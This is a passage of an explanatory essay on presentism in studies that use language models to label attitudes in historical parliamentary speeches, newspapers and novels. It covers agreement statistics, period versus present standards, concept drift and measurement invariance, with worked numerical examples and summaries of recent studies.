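# Presentism when language models measure values and attitudes in historical text

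## Measuring attitudes in old texts with a language model

Presentism means interpreting or judging the past by present-day concepts and norms. Historians have warned against it for about a century. The warning now matters to social scientists too, because many use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to label the attitudes in old speeches, newspapers and books. These models learned mostly from recent text, so their labels may reflect recent norms.

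In a typical study, a researcher takes thousands of parliamentary speeches, has a model mark each one as hostile to immigrants or not, and plots the hostile share by year. *Framing Migration* (Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues, 2025) does nearly this for Britain. It uses 118,603 statements from the record of both houses of Parliament that contain words such as "immigrant", "refugee" or "asylum". Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download, sorted the statements into solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture of the two, or neither. A second pass moved the mixed cases to one of the other labels. The study then calculated a net tone for each year from 1950 by subtracting the number of anti-solidarity statements from the number of solidarity statements and dividing by the total number of statements, which gives a number between −1 and +1. Net tone is lowest in 2025.

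That claim about seventy-five years of politics holds only if the same procedure assigns labels with the same meaning to a speech from 1955 and a speech from 2025.

### From a broad idea to a trend

The standard account of how a concept becomes a score comes from political science. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose and disputed set of meanings attached to a word like "hostility" or "democracy". The researcher chooses one formulation and defines it, which gives the second level, the systematized concept. The third level is the indicators, or procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. A measurement is valid when the scores capture the systematized concept. Measuring a trend adds another step, comparing scores from different years.

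Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, followed all of these steps. They began with solidarity, which they describe as an essentially contested concept, meaning one that is value-laden, ambiguous and open to change over time. They defined it as willingness to share resources and identified four grounds for offering or refusing it (common membership, need, mutual benefit, respect for difference). They put these into a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for labelling texts that a human or a model can follow, and revised it over several rounds with their coders. Trained student assistants then labelled 2,184 passages, with a majority vote deciding each one. Such labels, usually called expert labels, are the reference for checking a model's labels. Finally, the team put the definitions into a prompt and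 ran models on about 63,000 passages from 1867 to 2025.

Small rules in a codebook can have a large effect on the results. In both the British and the German prompts, even a slight expression of solidarity counts as solidarity, and support with conditions attached counts as mixed. In a House of Commons question from July 1968, the speaker wants a fair deal for immigrants already in Britain and then turns to their dependants: "They must be limited if those already here are to get a square deal." Qwen3-32B first labelled this mixed. With the second prompt, which was about the final intent behind the diplomatic framing, it labelled the same passage anti-solidarity. Both labels are reasonable, but if British politicians balanced their statements this way more often in some decades than in others, the choice of prompt changes the measured trend.

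Adcock and Collier insist on separating disputes about a concept from disputes about its measurement. A critic who thinks that limiting dependants is compatible with solidarity disputes the definition, while one who accepts the definition but thinks the model misapplied it to the 1968 question disputes the measurement. The researcher ought to decide before labelling starts whether to judge a speech by the norms of its own day or by today's, because that choice is about the concept. The British prompt contains the definitions and the text of the statement, with no date and no instruction about whose norms to apply.

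Until recently, measuring attitudes in old texts began with people reading some of them. For *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) hired five research assistants to label 7,626 segments from 17 million speeches in the US Congress, first for whether the segment concerned immigration and then for its tone. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to reproduce labels from examples, and applied it to the rest. The classifier could make mistakes, but it learned from human readings of the same kind of text, including old speeches.

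A modern language model doesn't need such examples. Researchers put the codebook in the prompt, and human readers check a sample of the results afterwards. In the British study, the model replaced human readers in three steps. It discarded 14.7% of the statements as irrelevant to migration to the UK, labelled the rest, and then resolved the mixed ones. Two co-authors checked 100 statements.

Language models are attractive for this work because they label text quickly and at low cost. *Fine-Grained Detection of Solidarity for Women and Migrants* (2024), an earlier paper from the German project, used GPT-4 to label 18,300 passages for about 500 euros. Qwen3-32B took about three seconds per prompt on a single graphics card, so one pass over all the British statements would take roughly four days.

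### How a model assigns a label

A language model computes probabilities for words in context. Card and colleagues used an older model, BERT, to measure how far a sentence likens immigrants to animals. They deleted the word for the immigrants from each sentence and had BERT compute how probable various words were in the gap. In "the tendency of … to flock together", for example, words for animals become more likely. The total probability of the animal words gave the sentence's score, and these scores correlated at 0.73 with human judgements of whether an animal word would fit.

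Newer models continue a text instead of filling a gap in it, but they label text on the same principle. The prompt contains the codebook, the speech and a request for one label from a fixed list. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses a template with a role, definitions of the topic and categories, a description of the data, rules for applying the categories, the exact wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. The model then produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from the probabilities it has computed, until a label appears. It outputs "anti-solidarity" when the codebook, the speech and the patterns from training together make that a more likely continuation than "none", without a separate step to establish what the speaker meant in 1968.

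Those patterns come from two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text from a collection that is mostly recent, because people have written and digitised far more in the past few decades than survives in usable form from any earlier period. This gives the model its prior, meaning the predictions it starts from before it processes a particular text and instructions. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model using sample answers and ratings of its output. Post-training enables the model to follow a codebook, but it also instils current norms of acceptable speech, including how to talk about immigrants.

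*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained in the present may import present-day knowledge, assumptions, styles or norms into the past, however carefully researchers prompt or tune them. The essay is about simulating people of the past. Labelling their speeches is easier because the model has the original words to work from, but the same training still shapes the labels.

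### Accuracy, F1 and Krippendorff's alpha

The usual way to check the model's labels is to compare them with expert labels on a sample. Suppose experts and a model have both labelled 1,000 speeches, and the experts found 50 of them hostile.

| | Expert: hostile | Expert: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hostile | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model: not hostile | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

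Accuracy is the share of speeches on which the two labels match, which here is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Despite this high accuracy, the model missed 30 of the 50 hostile speeches, and half of the speeches it marked as hostile were not hostile. A program that labeled every speech "not hostile" would also score 95%.

F1 ignores correct "not hostile" labels. It is twice the number of hits, divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. Here that is 40 / (40 + 20 + 30), or 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program that always prints "not hostile" scores 0.

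Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The expert and the model disagree on 5% of speeches. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the pooled 2,000, of which 90 are "hostile", would differ, which is about 8.6% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.086, or about 0.42. If half of the speeches had been hostile, the same 50 errors, split evenly between misses and false alarms, would have given an F1 of 0.95 and an alpha of 0.90.

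Many labels in this work are rare, which can make high accuracy or agreement misleading. Only about 1% of speeches in Congress concern immigration, so a classifier that never found one would be 99% accurate. Card and colleagues used keywords to choose segments for labelling, which raised the relevant share to nearly half, so their classifier's accuracy of about 90% on relevance is informative. In one of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, human coders agreed with each other 90% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.37. Kostikova and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every label with equal weight, so failure on a rare label lowers the score as much as failure on a common one. One of their models, Llama-4-Scout, had an F1 of 0.78 on solidarity and 0.04 on the much rarer mixed label.

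These scores are only as reliable as the reference labels behind them. In the British study, the two human checkers had a Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected statistic much like alpha, of only 0.42 with each other on the four labels. Qwen3-32B reached 0.69 with one of them and 0.35 with the other. Agreement was much higher on distinguishing solidarity from anti-solidarity, which Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably care about most. But 100 statements drawn at random from the whole record include only a handful from most decades, too few to show whether the errors change with the date of the speech.

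### Presentism as a measurement error

The classic attack on presentism is Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). It criticizes British historians who told the past as a story of progress, with Protestants and whigs (the forerunners of the Liberals) as its heroes. Butterfield objected to their method more than to their politics. He argued that a historian who studies the past "with direct and perpetual reference to the present" ends up sorting its people into those who furthered progress and those who stood in its way. Luther becomes a founder of modern liberty, though people in his time had quite different concerns. Butterfield wanted historians of the sixteenth century to ask why people then were so given to persecution, and to answer in terms that made sense to those people. He conceded that no historian can step entirely outside his own age.

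David Hackett Fischer, in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), called the error the fallacy of *nunc pro tunc*, Latin for "now for then". Not every historian accepts the charge. Steven Lawson has pointed out that present-day concerns about race led historians to evidence that their predecessors had overlooked, such as resistance among the enslaved, and that Quakers and abolitionists condemned slavery at the time. An age seldom has one set of norms. (Philosophers use the same word for the unrelated view that only present things exist.)

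In measurement, presentism can be defined narrowly as the error of applying present-day norms when the stated aim was to measure something else. A researcher who sets out to score Victorian speeches by the norms of 2026, and says so, has made no mistake. The error occurs when the stated aim is to find out how hostile the speakers were by the standards of their day, but the labels reflect ours. A codebook that sorts text into solidarity and anti-solidarity is fairly close to Butterfield's division of people into friends and enemies of progress, and a careless coder, human or model, could confuse the two.

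Such errors can create a false trend. Suppose the table above describes the 2020s, and that 5% of speeches were hostile in the 1950s too. The model again finds 20 of the 50 hostile speeches, but it wrongly marks 60 others as hostile instead of 20, because phrases that were routine then are offensive now. The plotted share of hostile speeches is then 8% for the 1950s and 4% for the 2020s, so hostility appears to have halved when it actually stayed the same. Accuracy over the two periods together is 93%, which would worry few readers.

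Random mistakes would mostly add noise to the curve, but systematic mistakes that vary with the date of the text can create a false trend or hide a real one. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) found a similar problem in a task with no moral content, extracting a climate signal from centuries-old text. Without examples to guide them, the models made errors that shifted warmer as the texts became more recent, and this pattern held across six independently developed model families. The cause is less clear, because a model that correctly inferred the date and applied a sensible expectation for the period would produce the same pattern as one that drifted towards the present.

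Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* describes a program that economists trained on present-day viewers' reactions to paintings and then ran on about 631,000 works dating back to 1400. The program labelled a group of naked bodies as disgusting, possibly because of contemporary biases it acquired in training.

Old text may also just be hard for both people and models to read. The German student assistants agreed less on a batch of mostly pre-1950 passages than on the first batch (a kappa of 0.47 against 0.62), and every model also did worse on the older passages. Card and colleagues, by contrast, found that their coders agreed about as well on early speeches as on late ones. Neither result settles whether the errors lean in a particular direction, which is what matters for measuring a trend.

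Can a language model label the attitudes of the past faithfully, and what does the answer imply for measuring values with models in general? AI developers now use one model to grade the values that another expresses, and they turn a contested idea into a score by much the same steps as researchers who measure attitudes in old texts.

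## Past standards and present standards as two things to measure

A researcher measuring how hostile an old speech was has to choose whose norms the coder applies. The two main choices are the norms of the speech's own time and those of the present, and either can give a sound measurement.

A coder applying the *period standard* works out what a text expressed by the norms and meanings of its own time, while one applying the *present standard* works out how the text measures up to today's norms. Either way, the coder must first find out what the words meant when they were written. The standards differ in which norms the coder then compares that meaning with. Today's norms cover words as well as opinions, so a text can fail the present standard even if its writer meant nothing unkind.

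P is the correct label for a text under the period standard, and N (for "now") is the correct label under the present standard. A label is a presentist error only when the researcher asked for P, the coder gave N, and the two differ. A coder can also make the opposite mistake, giving P when the researcher asked for N. For example, an archivist may want to warn today's readers about insulting language, but the coder may leave an insult unflagged because it was common in 1910.

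Ordinary accuracy checks are bad at detecting when a coder applies the wrong standard. Suppose a researcher wants speeches labeled by the standard of their period, and the present standard gives the same label for 900 of 1,000 speeches. A coder who applies the present standard throughout still gets 90% of the labels right. All 100 errors fall on speeches where the norms have changed, which are the ones that matter most to a study of changing norms.

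### Three hard cases

In May 1867 the House of Commons rejected John Stuart Mill's proposal to give women the vote, by 196 votes to 73. A hypothetical MP among the 73 argues that women would clean up politics because they are morally purer than men. The speech supports votes for women under either standard, but whether it is sexist depends on the standard. By the norms of most MPs in 1867, it flattered women and asked for far more on their behalf than the House would grant, so the period label is "no". (The word "sexism" dates from the 1960s, so the coder has to translate the question first.) Today the same argument counts as a stereotype, which psychologists call benevolent sexism, so the present label is "yes". Anyone measuring sexism in the British Parliament will meet speeches like this, and using the wrong standard could make the early campaign for women's votes look like a rise in sexism.

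A Dutch reporter who wrote *eskimo* in 1900 was using the ordinary term, which many people now hear as a slur. The word alone is no evidence of contempt if the codebook covers the reporter's attitude at the time, but it is enough to code the article as potentially offensive if the codebook covers how a reader today might react. The norms about the word have changed, but it still refers to the same people, unlike in semantic change, where a word comes to mean something else.

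The hardest of the three is a pamphlet that attacks slavery in racist terms, for example by calling the enslaved a childlike race corrupted by cruel masters. The writer opposes slavery by any standard and holds a racist view of Black people by the present one. How that view is labeled by the period's standard depends on whose opinions the coder takes to represent the period, since many white readers would have found the description unremarkable or even generous, while many Black abolitionists would not have.

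| Text | Question | Period standard | Present standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP praises women's purity | Supports votes for women? | Yes | Yes |
| MP praises women's purity | Sexist? | No, by the norms of most MPs | Yes |
| Article of 1900 says *eskimo* | Offensive term? | No | Yes |
| Racist attack on slavery | Opposes slavery? | Yes | Yes |
| Racist attack on slavery | Demeans Black people? | Depends on whose norms | Yes |

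Some of the apparent conflict between past and present standards goes away when the codebook has a separate question for each attitude. If it has only one label for "racial attitudes", running from progressive to regressive, the coder must weigh a text's opposition to slavery against its racial contempt, and the choice of standard will probably decide which counts more.

### Offensive terms in Dutch newspapers

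Libraries and museums that put old newspapers online have a good reason to use the present standard, because they want to know which terms may hurt or mislead today's readers. Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026), in *LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether language models could find such terms. They used 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941, each with one highlighted word from a list of 88. Nineteen experts and 329 crowd workers had labelled the excerpts as contentious or not.

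The models got the same instructions as the people. The long prompt defined a term as contentious if it was potentially offensive, derogatory, hurtful or otherwise inappropriate "by current standards", and suggested that coders ask themselves whether they would use the word in a similar sentence. Even slightly contentious terms counted as contentious. The short prompt began "Based on current standards" and required a yes-or-no answer. Zhao and colleagues ran both versions in Dutch and English, with and without a request for a reason, for a total of eight prompts per model.

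GPT-4o did best with the long English prompt and a reason, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 with the human coders, while LLaMA-3-70B reached 0.50 at best. Alpha was 0.58 among experts and 0.51 among crowd workers, so the models agreed with the human coders about as well as crowd workers agreed with each other. On the 1,254 excerpts where the human coders were unanimous, alpha rose to 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for LLaMA, and against the experts alone it was almost perfect.

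But alpha doesn't show whether a model labels too many excerpts as contentious or too few. The human majority found about a quarter of the excerpts contentious. LLaMA marked 37% with the long English prompt and a reason, and 21% to 23% with the short English prompt. Its alpha was 0.50 in both cases. A curator who looked only at agreement would have no reason to prefer either prompt, though the long one produces over 50% more warnings. Zhao and colleagues describe both models as prone to over-labelling, which is true of GPT-4o with every prompt but of LLaMA only with the long ones.

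With the best long prompt, GPT-4o labelled 44 of the 88 terms as contentious more often than people did, and 11 less often. For LLaMA, the counts were 52 and 13. The excess was clearest for outdated names of peoples, such as *eskimo* and *indiaan*, and for religious and occupational terms with a colonial history, such as *muzelman* (Muslim) and *koelie* (coolie).

The models got the present standard wrong, which is different from presentism, although the paper comes close to calling it that when it warns that models may project modern interpretations onto old expressions. The researchers asked for a modern judgement, and the human coders, who were also modern and had the same instructions, more often found the word acceptable in context. For example, *koppensneller*, "headhunter", was in some excerpts the name of a type of knife, and *primitief* described the condition of a plantation, but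 both models often labelled these as contentious. Calling a plantation primitive was not offensive in 1900 and is not offensive now, though calling people primitive is. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models had learned from contemporary text to associate certain words with harm, and that this association outweighed the context.

The evidence is weaker for a word like *koelie*. People disagreed about many of these excerpts, and a model that takes the stricter side of a real disagreement hasn't obviously made a mistake. But the models failed to reflect that disagreement. When the researchers ran each excerpt several times with some randomness in the output, the models nearly always gave it the same label each time, even where the human coders were split.

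The human coders may have made some of the errors. In a few excerpts, *homo* meant "human" and *marron* meant "brown", and the coders flagged these harmless older senses more often than the models did. The paper counts these as misses by the models, but if *marron* meant "brown", "not contentious" looks like the right label by past or present standards, and the reference label is wrong.

Both models date from 2024, and several newer generations have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The study also had no labels based on the standards of the excerpts' own time to compare with. Having people and models code the same excerpts twice, once by past standards and once by present ones, would show whether a model can switch standards when told to.

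### Can anyone today apply a period standard?

There is a serious argument that such an experiment would be pointless because the period standard is out of everyone's reach, human or machine. It goes like this:

1. To apply the period standard, a coder must work out what a text meant to people at the time and how it compared with their norms.
2. Every reader comes to an old text with concepts and expectations from the reader's own time.
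3. No reader can put all of these aside, or step outside them to check what they are doing.
4. So present-day concepts shape every judgement about what a text meant in its own time.
5. A judgement shaped by present-day concepts is an application of a present standard.
6. So nobody in the present can apply the period standard.

The second premise has good support, some of it from Quentin Skinner, the historian best known for insisting on historical context. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), he concedes that nobody can study what a past writer said without some expectations about what the writer must have been saying. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer went further in *Truth and Method* (1960). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* explains that he thought historians could not reconstruct an author's inner experience, and that all understanding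 starts from prejudgements, the literal sense of the German word for prejudice.

Neither of them accepts the conclusion, however, and it doesn't follow, because a judgement can be shaped by the present without applying a present standard. Someone who learns Japanese as an adult may always hear it as a foreigner, but can still learn which words are rude in Japan. Their first language affects how they learn, but it doesn't determine which words they end up treating as rude, because Japanese speakers keep correcting their mistakes.

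Surviving evidence can be used to correct misreadings of writers who are no longer alive. Skinner gives the example of Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius had a doctrine of the separation of powers, the idea that freedom depends on keeping these two roles apart. Skinner thinks the debate is meaningless. The doctrine grew out of an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody made until about two centuries after Marsilius died, so he could not have meant to join a debate whose terms did not yet exist. The passage itself comes from Aristotle's *Politics* and isn't about political freedom. Skinner also read Marsilius with twentieth-century expectations, but he reached this result by checking them against dates and sources.

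Skinner recommends that the historian first set out everything an utterance could conventionally have communicated on that occasion, and then use the surrounding language to narrow this down to what the writer meant. For the MP of 1867, this means reading other speeches about women's purity to see how speakers usually used the phrase in arguments, and then reading the rest of the debate to see whether opponents took it as flattery, a joke or a demand. The aim is to establish how an utterance, on its occasion, "ought to have been taken", a phrase Skinner borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin in *Interpretation and the Understanding of Speech Acts*. A coder could not tell from a dictionary of 1867 alone that a speaker was being ironic.

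Gadamer replies that prejudgements let a reader begin to understand a text and can change as the reading goes on. But he also doubted that any method or set of rules could be the foundation of understanding. This is an objection to relying on a codebook, whether it applies past or present standards and whether the coder is a human or a model. The sensible response is to expect less of the codebook. It can't guarantee that a coder has understood a speech, but it does require the coder to state that understanding in a form someone else can check.

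Another worry is that the codebook uses modern terms. Nobody in 1867 sorted speeches into "solidarity" and "anti-solidarity". David Armitage (2022), in *In Defense of Presentism*, treats translating old ideas into modern terms as more or less unavoidable, because historians write for people alive today. He asks for a "controlled" anachronism, in which the writer stays aware of the gap between the old idea and the new word. He also points out that reconstructing how people in the past reasoned does not mean approving of the results. Likewise, a coder who labels the MP "not sexist" by the standards of the period is not endorsing the MP's view of women.

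The argument therefore shows that period labels are fallible and that some will be wrong in ways nobody can now detect. Agreement among historians only partly protects against such errors, since they may share a modern blind spot. A better test is to have coders predict something that was recorded at the time, such as which speeches drew protests from other members, before they see the record. If the strong form of the sceptic's view were right, historians with years of reading should do no better than anyone else.

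### Declaring a present viewpoint

Another option is to give up the period standard and say so. In *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs*, Andrew Piper (2025) had language models draw morals, or life lessons, from over 9,000 Wikipedia plot summaries of twentieth- and twenty-first-century novels. He assigned prompts at random, so that no single wording would determine the results, and then grouped the keywords from the morals by how often they occurred together. He calls the approach reflexive and perspectival, and the result a "culturally situated" view of literary history. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a related paper, describes finding the moral of a story as "inherently perspectival", with possible answers that don't come from a fixed list.

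Piper's paper is a good example of a harmless use of the present standard, though it does not defend that standard as such. A Wikipedia summary is a recent reader's account of a novel, and the model adds a second recent reading. If summaries of novels from the 1920s yield more lessons about duty than summaries of novels from the 2010s, that is a finding about how the two sets of books look today. Citing it as evidence of what novelists in the 1920s wanted to teach would be presentist.

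The present standard even has an advantage for studying trends, because it judges every year by the same norms, while the period standard uses norms that change over time. If a researcher counts speeches as hostile only when they were harsh by the norms of their own decade, the hostile share could stay flat for a century even if speeches across Parliament became much harsher or milder. Both curves are correct, but the present standard shows how far each decade stood from today's norms, and the period standard shows how often speakers broke the norms of their own time.

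### The historians' quarrel

Historians have already argued about much of this, more heatedly. Writing in *Perspectives on History*, the magazine of the American Historical Association, in 2002, the association's president Lynn Hunt criticized two habits as presentism: interpreting the past in present-day terms, and losing interest in any period before the recent past. She objected mainly to the moral complacency of readers who measure the past against the present and usually find themselves superior, since "the Greeks had slavery" and "even David Hume was a racist". She wanted historians to question this feeling of superiority, though she did not call such findings irrelevant and she rejected outright relativism. Her students were quick to condemn Hegel's racist remarks about Africa, but came to see that their condescension towards him followed his own belief that later generations see further.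 Hunt saw no ready solution and recommended a "fruitful tension" between present concerns and respect for the past.

Twenty years later another president of the association, James Sweet, made a similar complaint in *Perspectives on History* (2022). He argued that history written through current concerns with race, gender and capitalism often ignores "the values and mores of people in their own times". One of his examples was the *New York Times*'s 1619 Project on slavery in America. Another was tours of Elmina Castle, a slave-trading fort in Ghana, which were tailored to African Americans even though less than 1% of the captives who passed through it went to North America. He also criticised conservative Supreme Court justices for using only the history that suited them. The column caused an uproar, and within two days Sweet apologised for the harm it had done, but maintained that he had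 been trying to point out a real flaw in method.

Much of the uproar was about American politics and the standing of Black scholarship, but two of the replies bear directly on measurement. In *Two Cheers for Presentism* (2022), David Bell wrote that the kind of presentism he meant cannot simply be "corrected for", like measurement error in an experiment, and that present concerns can reveal things about the past that people at the time did not always see. He is right about the questions historians choose to ask. His argument is less convincing when a coder labels text under a written rule, because the researcher has already fixed the question and the coder can get the answer wrong.

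Priya Satia (2022), a historian of the British Empire, made the more damaging reply. She observed that Sweet's column named no historian who had ignored the values of the past, and asked, in effect, whose values those were. When Indian rebels in 1857 wrote of their fury at the daily humiliations of British racism, race was *their* contemporary social justice issue. Satia argued that when historians listen only to the powerful, the past looks more foreign than it was. On this view, treating anti-racism as a modern invention misreads the period.

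Satia's objection shows that "the norms of its own time" is an incomplete instruction, though the period standard remains usable. A coder who judges the racist antislavery pamphlet by slaveholders' norms will call it dangerously sympathetic to Black people. One who uses white abolitionists' norms may find it ordinary, and one who uses Black abolitionists' norms may find it insulting. A researcher who wants period labels therefore has to specify a group as well as a date. The present standard also requires a specified group, as the Dutch coders' split votes show.

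## Changes in words, norms and frequency over time

A researcher who has decided whose norms to apply can still get a false trend, because speeches, attitudes, language and definitions all change between one period and another. Notation from machine learning helps to keep these changes apart. In it, x is a text, y is its correct label (say, hostile or not hostile), and P is a probability. Four things can change:

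- The texts themselves, P(x). British MPs who spoke about immigration in the 1960s often discussed the Commonwealth, while those of the 2020s often discuss small boats in the Channel. The subject has changed, whether or not MPs are more hostile.
- How common the attitude is, P(y). The Commons heavily rejected votes for women in 1867 but backed them in June 1917 by 385 votes to 55.
- How people express the attitude, P(y given x), which is the probability that a text with a certain wording deserves the label. An MP who disliked immigrants might have said so in openly racial terms in 1960, while a later MP with the same dislike might mention only the pressure on housing. Complaints about housing then become stronger evidence of hostility than they were.
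- The definition of y. The MP of 1867 who praised women's purity becomes sexist if a codebook that counted only open contempt is widened to include benevolent sexism, though his speech and his attitude stay the same.

Researchers studying social change usually want to measure P(y), the distribution of labels. *Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between a text's features and its correct label. It includes changes in expression and in definition but not a change of subject, though some writers use the term for any change in the data.

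A change in how common an attitude is can also cause concept drift when the wording is ambiguous. Suppose 20% of hostile speeches mention housing, compared with 10% of other speeches. If half of all speeches are hostile, about 67% of those that mention housing are hostile. If only a tenth of all speeches are hostile, that figure drops to about 18%, even though both groups mention housing at the same rates as before. A model that has learned how common hostility was in one period can therefore misjudge ambiguous speeches from another, even if every word has kept its meaning.

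### Measurement invariance

Comparing two periods requires *measurement invariance*, the condition that the same underlying attitude gets the same score regardless of when the text was written. For a yes-or-no label such as "hostile", the model's hit rate (the share of hostile speeches it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of other speeches it flags) must each stay the same across periods.

Suppose that 30% of speeches were hostile in both 1850 and 2000. The model correctly flags 90% of the hostile speeches from each year. It also wrongly flags 25% of the non-hostile speeches from 1850 but only 5% of those from 2000, perhaps because the ordinary vocabulary of 1850 now sounds harsh.

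| Per 1,000 speeches | 1850 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 300 | 300 |
| Hostile and flagged | 270 | 270 |
| Not hostile but flagged | 175 | 35 |
| All flagged | 445 | 305 |

Measured hostility falls from 44.5% to 30.5%, even though the true share of hostility stays the same. The measured share equals the hit rate times the true share, plus the false-alarm rate times one minus the true share.

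The same error rates can also hide a real change. If only 8.5% of speeches had been hostile in 1850, the model would have flagged about 30.5% of all speeches from that year, the same share as in 2000. The measured curve would have stayed flat while hostility more than tripled. This error can't be detected from the curve alone, but experts can read a sample from each period to estimate the error rates and correct the 1850 figure.

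If a model's error rates are the same in every period, the direction of a measured trend is trustworthy, but its size may still be wrong. With a 90% hit rate and a 25% false-alarm rate in both years, a true fall of 10 percentage points would appear as a fall of 6.5, because these errors shrink every difference by 35%. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar problem between languages. For projects with few annotated documents, it recommends setting each value's threshold so that the classifier assigns the value as often as the annotators did. This method still understated differences between languages by about 40%, and differences between genres kept their size only because two errors cancelled out. Each language also had its own team of annotators, so some of the measured difference may reflect the teams. A project that hires one team for the nineteenth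 century and another for the twentieth would have the same problem.

### How HALTT traces words that became insults

Semantic change causes some false alarms. A word often gains a meaning without losing the old one, so a coder has to work out which meaning a text uses. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) built a lexicon of English words that have gained a derogatory meaning but kept an innocent one.

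The researchers began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and looked up the definitions in Wiktionary. Removing very short words, plurals and words without a usable entry left 6,696. They then kept words that had at least one meaning tagged as offensive and at least one neutral meaning. Each word also had to appear at least four times both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in a collection of online posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums. Finally, they dropped words that were very common or had more than 30 definitions, which left 2,503.

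Next, Franzese and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the definitions of each word without the word itself, and asked whether at least one meaning was offensive and at least one was not. They hid the word because a model that sees it tends to rely on present-day associations instead of the definitions. For example, the definition "a young woman, girl, or traditional female servant" is harmless, but a model trained on recent text may classify the word itself, *wench*, as offensive.

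This step cut the list from 2,503 words to 522. Wiktionary tags all 2,503 as having both an offensive and a neutral meaning, so an accurate filter should have kept nearly all of them. A version of the prompt with example quotations kept 97%, but the team discarded it as too weak. Hiding the word is a sensible precaution, but the paper reports no run with the word visible, so how much it helps is unclear.

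To find words whose status had changed, the team had two Gemini 3 models go through the 522 words in two roles, an early twentieth-century linguist and a present-day specialist in online abuse. A word became a candidate if a model listed it as hateful in one role but not the other. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates, and runs of different models shared about 5%, so the team ran each model ten times, pooled its candidates, and kept the 23 words that both models had found. A manual review removed four, leaving 19, including *wench*, *tart* and *karen*.

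Franzese and colleagues considered letting a model judge the whole list alone but rejected the idea. Open models were too slow to reason about the history of thousands of words, and the team expected the models' training to bias their answers towards the present. They write that models tend to classify a word that is offensive today as having always been offensive. They cite earlier research for this tendency and did not measure it themselves.

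Their own prompt shows how easily present-day judgements can enter the method. The instructions for the early-twentieth-century linguist gave *snowflake* and *retarded* as examples of inoffensive words, and *eskimo* as an offensive one. Both inoffensive examples are among the final 19 words, so finding them is weak evidence that the method works. *Eskimo* was as ordinary in English then as in Dutch, so the researchers asked their linguist of 1910 to apply a much later norm.

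All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspaper editors kept most insults out of print and extremist forums are full of them. The newspapers may also make some words look more innocent than they were. *Wench* could already mean a promiscuous woman in Chaucer's time, and early American newspapers used it in advertisements for the sale of enslaved women. A coder who assumed that *wench* simply meant "young woman" in that period would avoid presentism but could miss real contempt.

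### Hate-speech classifiers outside their training years

Researchers knew well before chatbots that classifiers trained on text from one period tend to do worse on text from another. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) lists earlier findings of this kind for topics, sentiment, political ideology and hate speech. The hate-speech example is a 2020 paper by Komal Florio and others. According to Franzese and colleagues, its models lost more than 10 to 15% of their macro-F1 on posts far from the training period.

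Running a present-day model on old speeches means applying it backward in time, which may be easier than applying it forward. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) tested comment-moderation classifiers in both directions. Classifiers trained on earlier comments did clearly worse on later ones, especially after Covid-19 brought in new words, while those trained on later comments did little or no worse on earlier ones. The paper suggests that news vocabulary accumulates, so later comments still contain most of the older words. This result is encouraging for labelling comments from a few years ago, but it can't be extended to text from 1850, because recent text has lost many of the meanings that were common then.

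Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers argue that models rely too much on older associations, such as *gammon* meaning ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's apparent decay comes from a change in P(y), the share of posts that are hateful, and only the rest can reflect changes in language. Another model in the test, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it labelled everything "not hateful". Its F1 on the other posts therefore depends only on their share of the sample, and implies that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. With those shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful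 posts in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 36%. Had both rates stayed the same, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63, because the ratio of false alarms to hits rises when hateful posts are rarer.

A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that the second replaced one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so the label should have stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its label in 9% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Newer models may do better, and old speeches are more likely to contain forgotten words than recent coinages. Still, a change in vocabulary can evidently change a label even when the meaning stays the same.

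### Human rights reports and a changing standard

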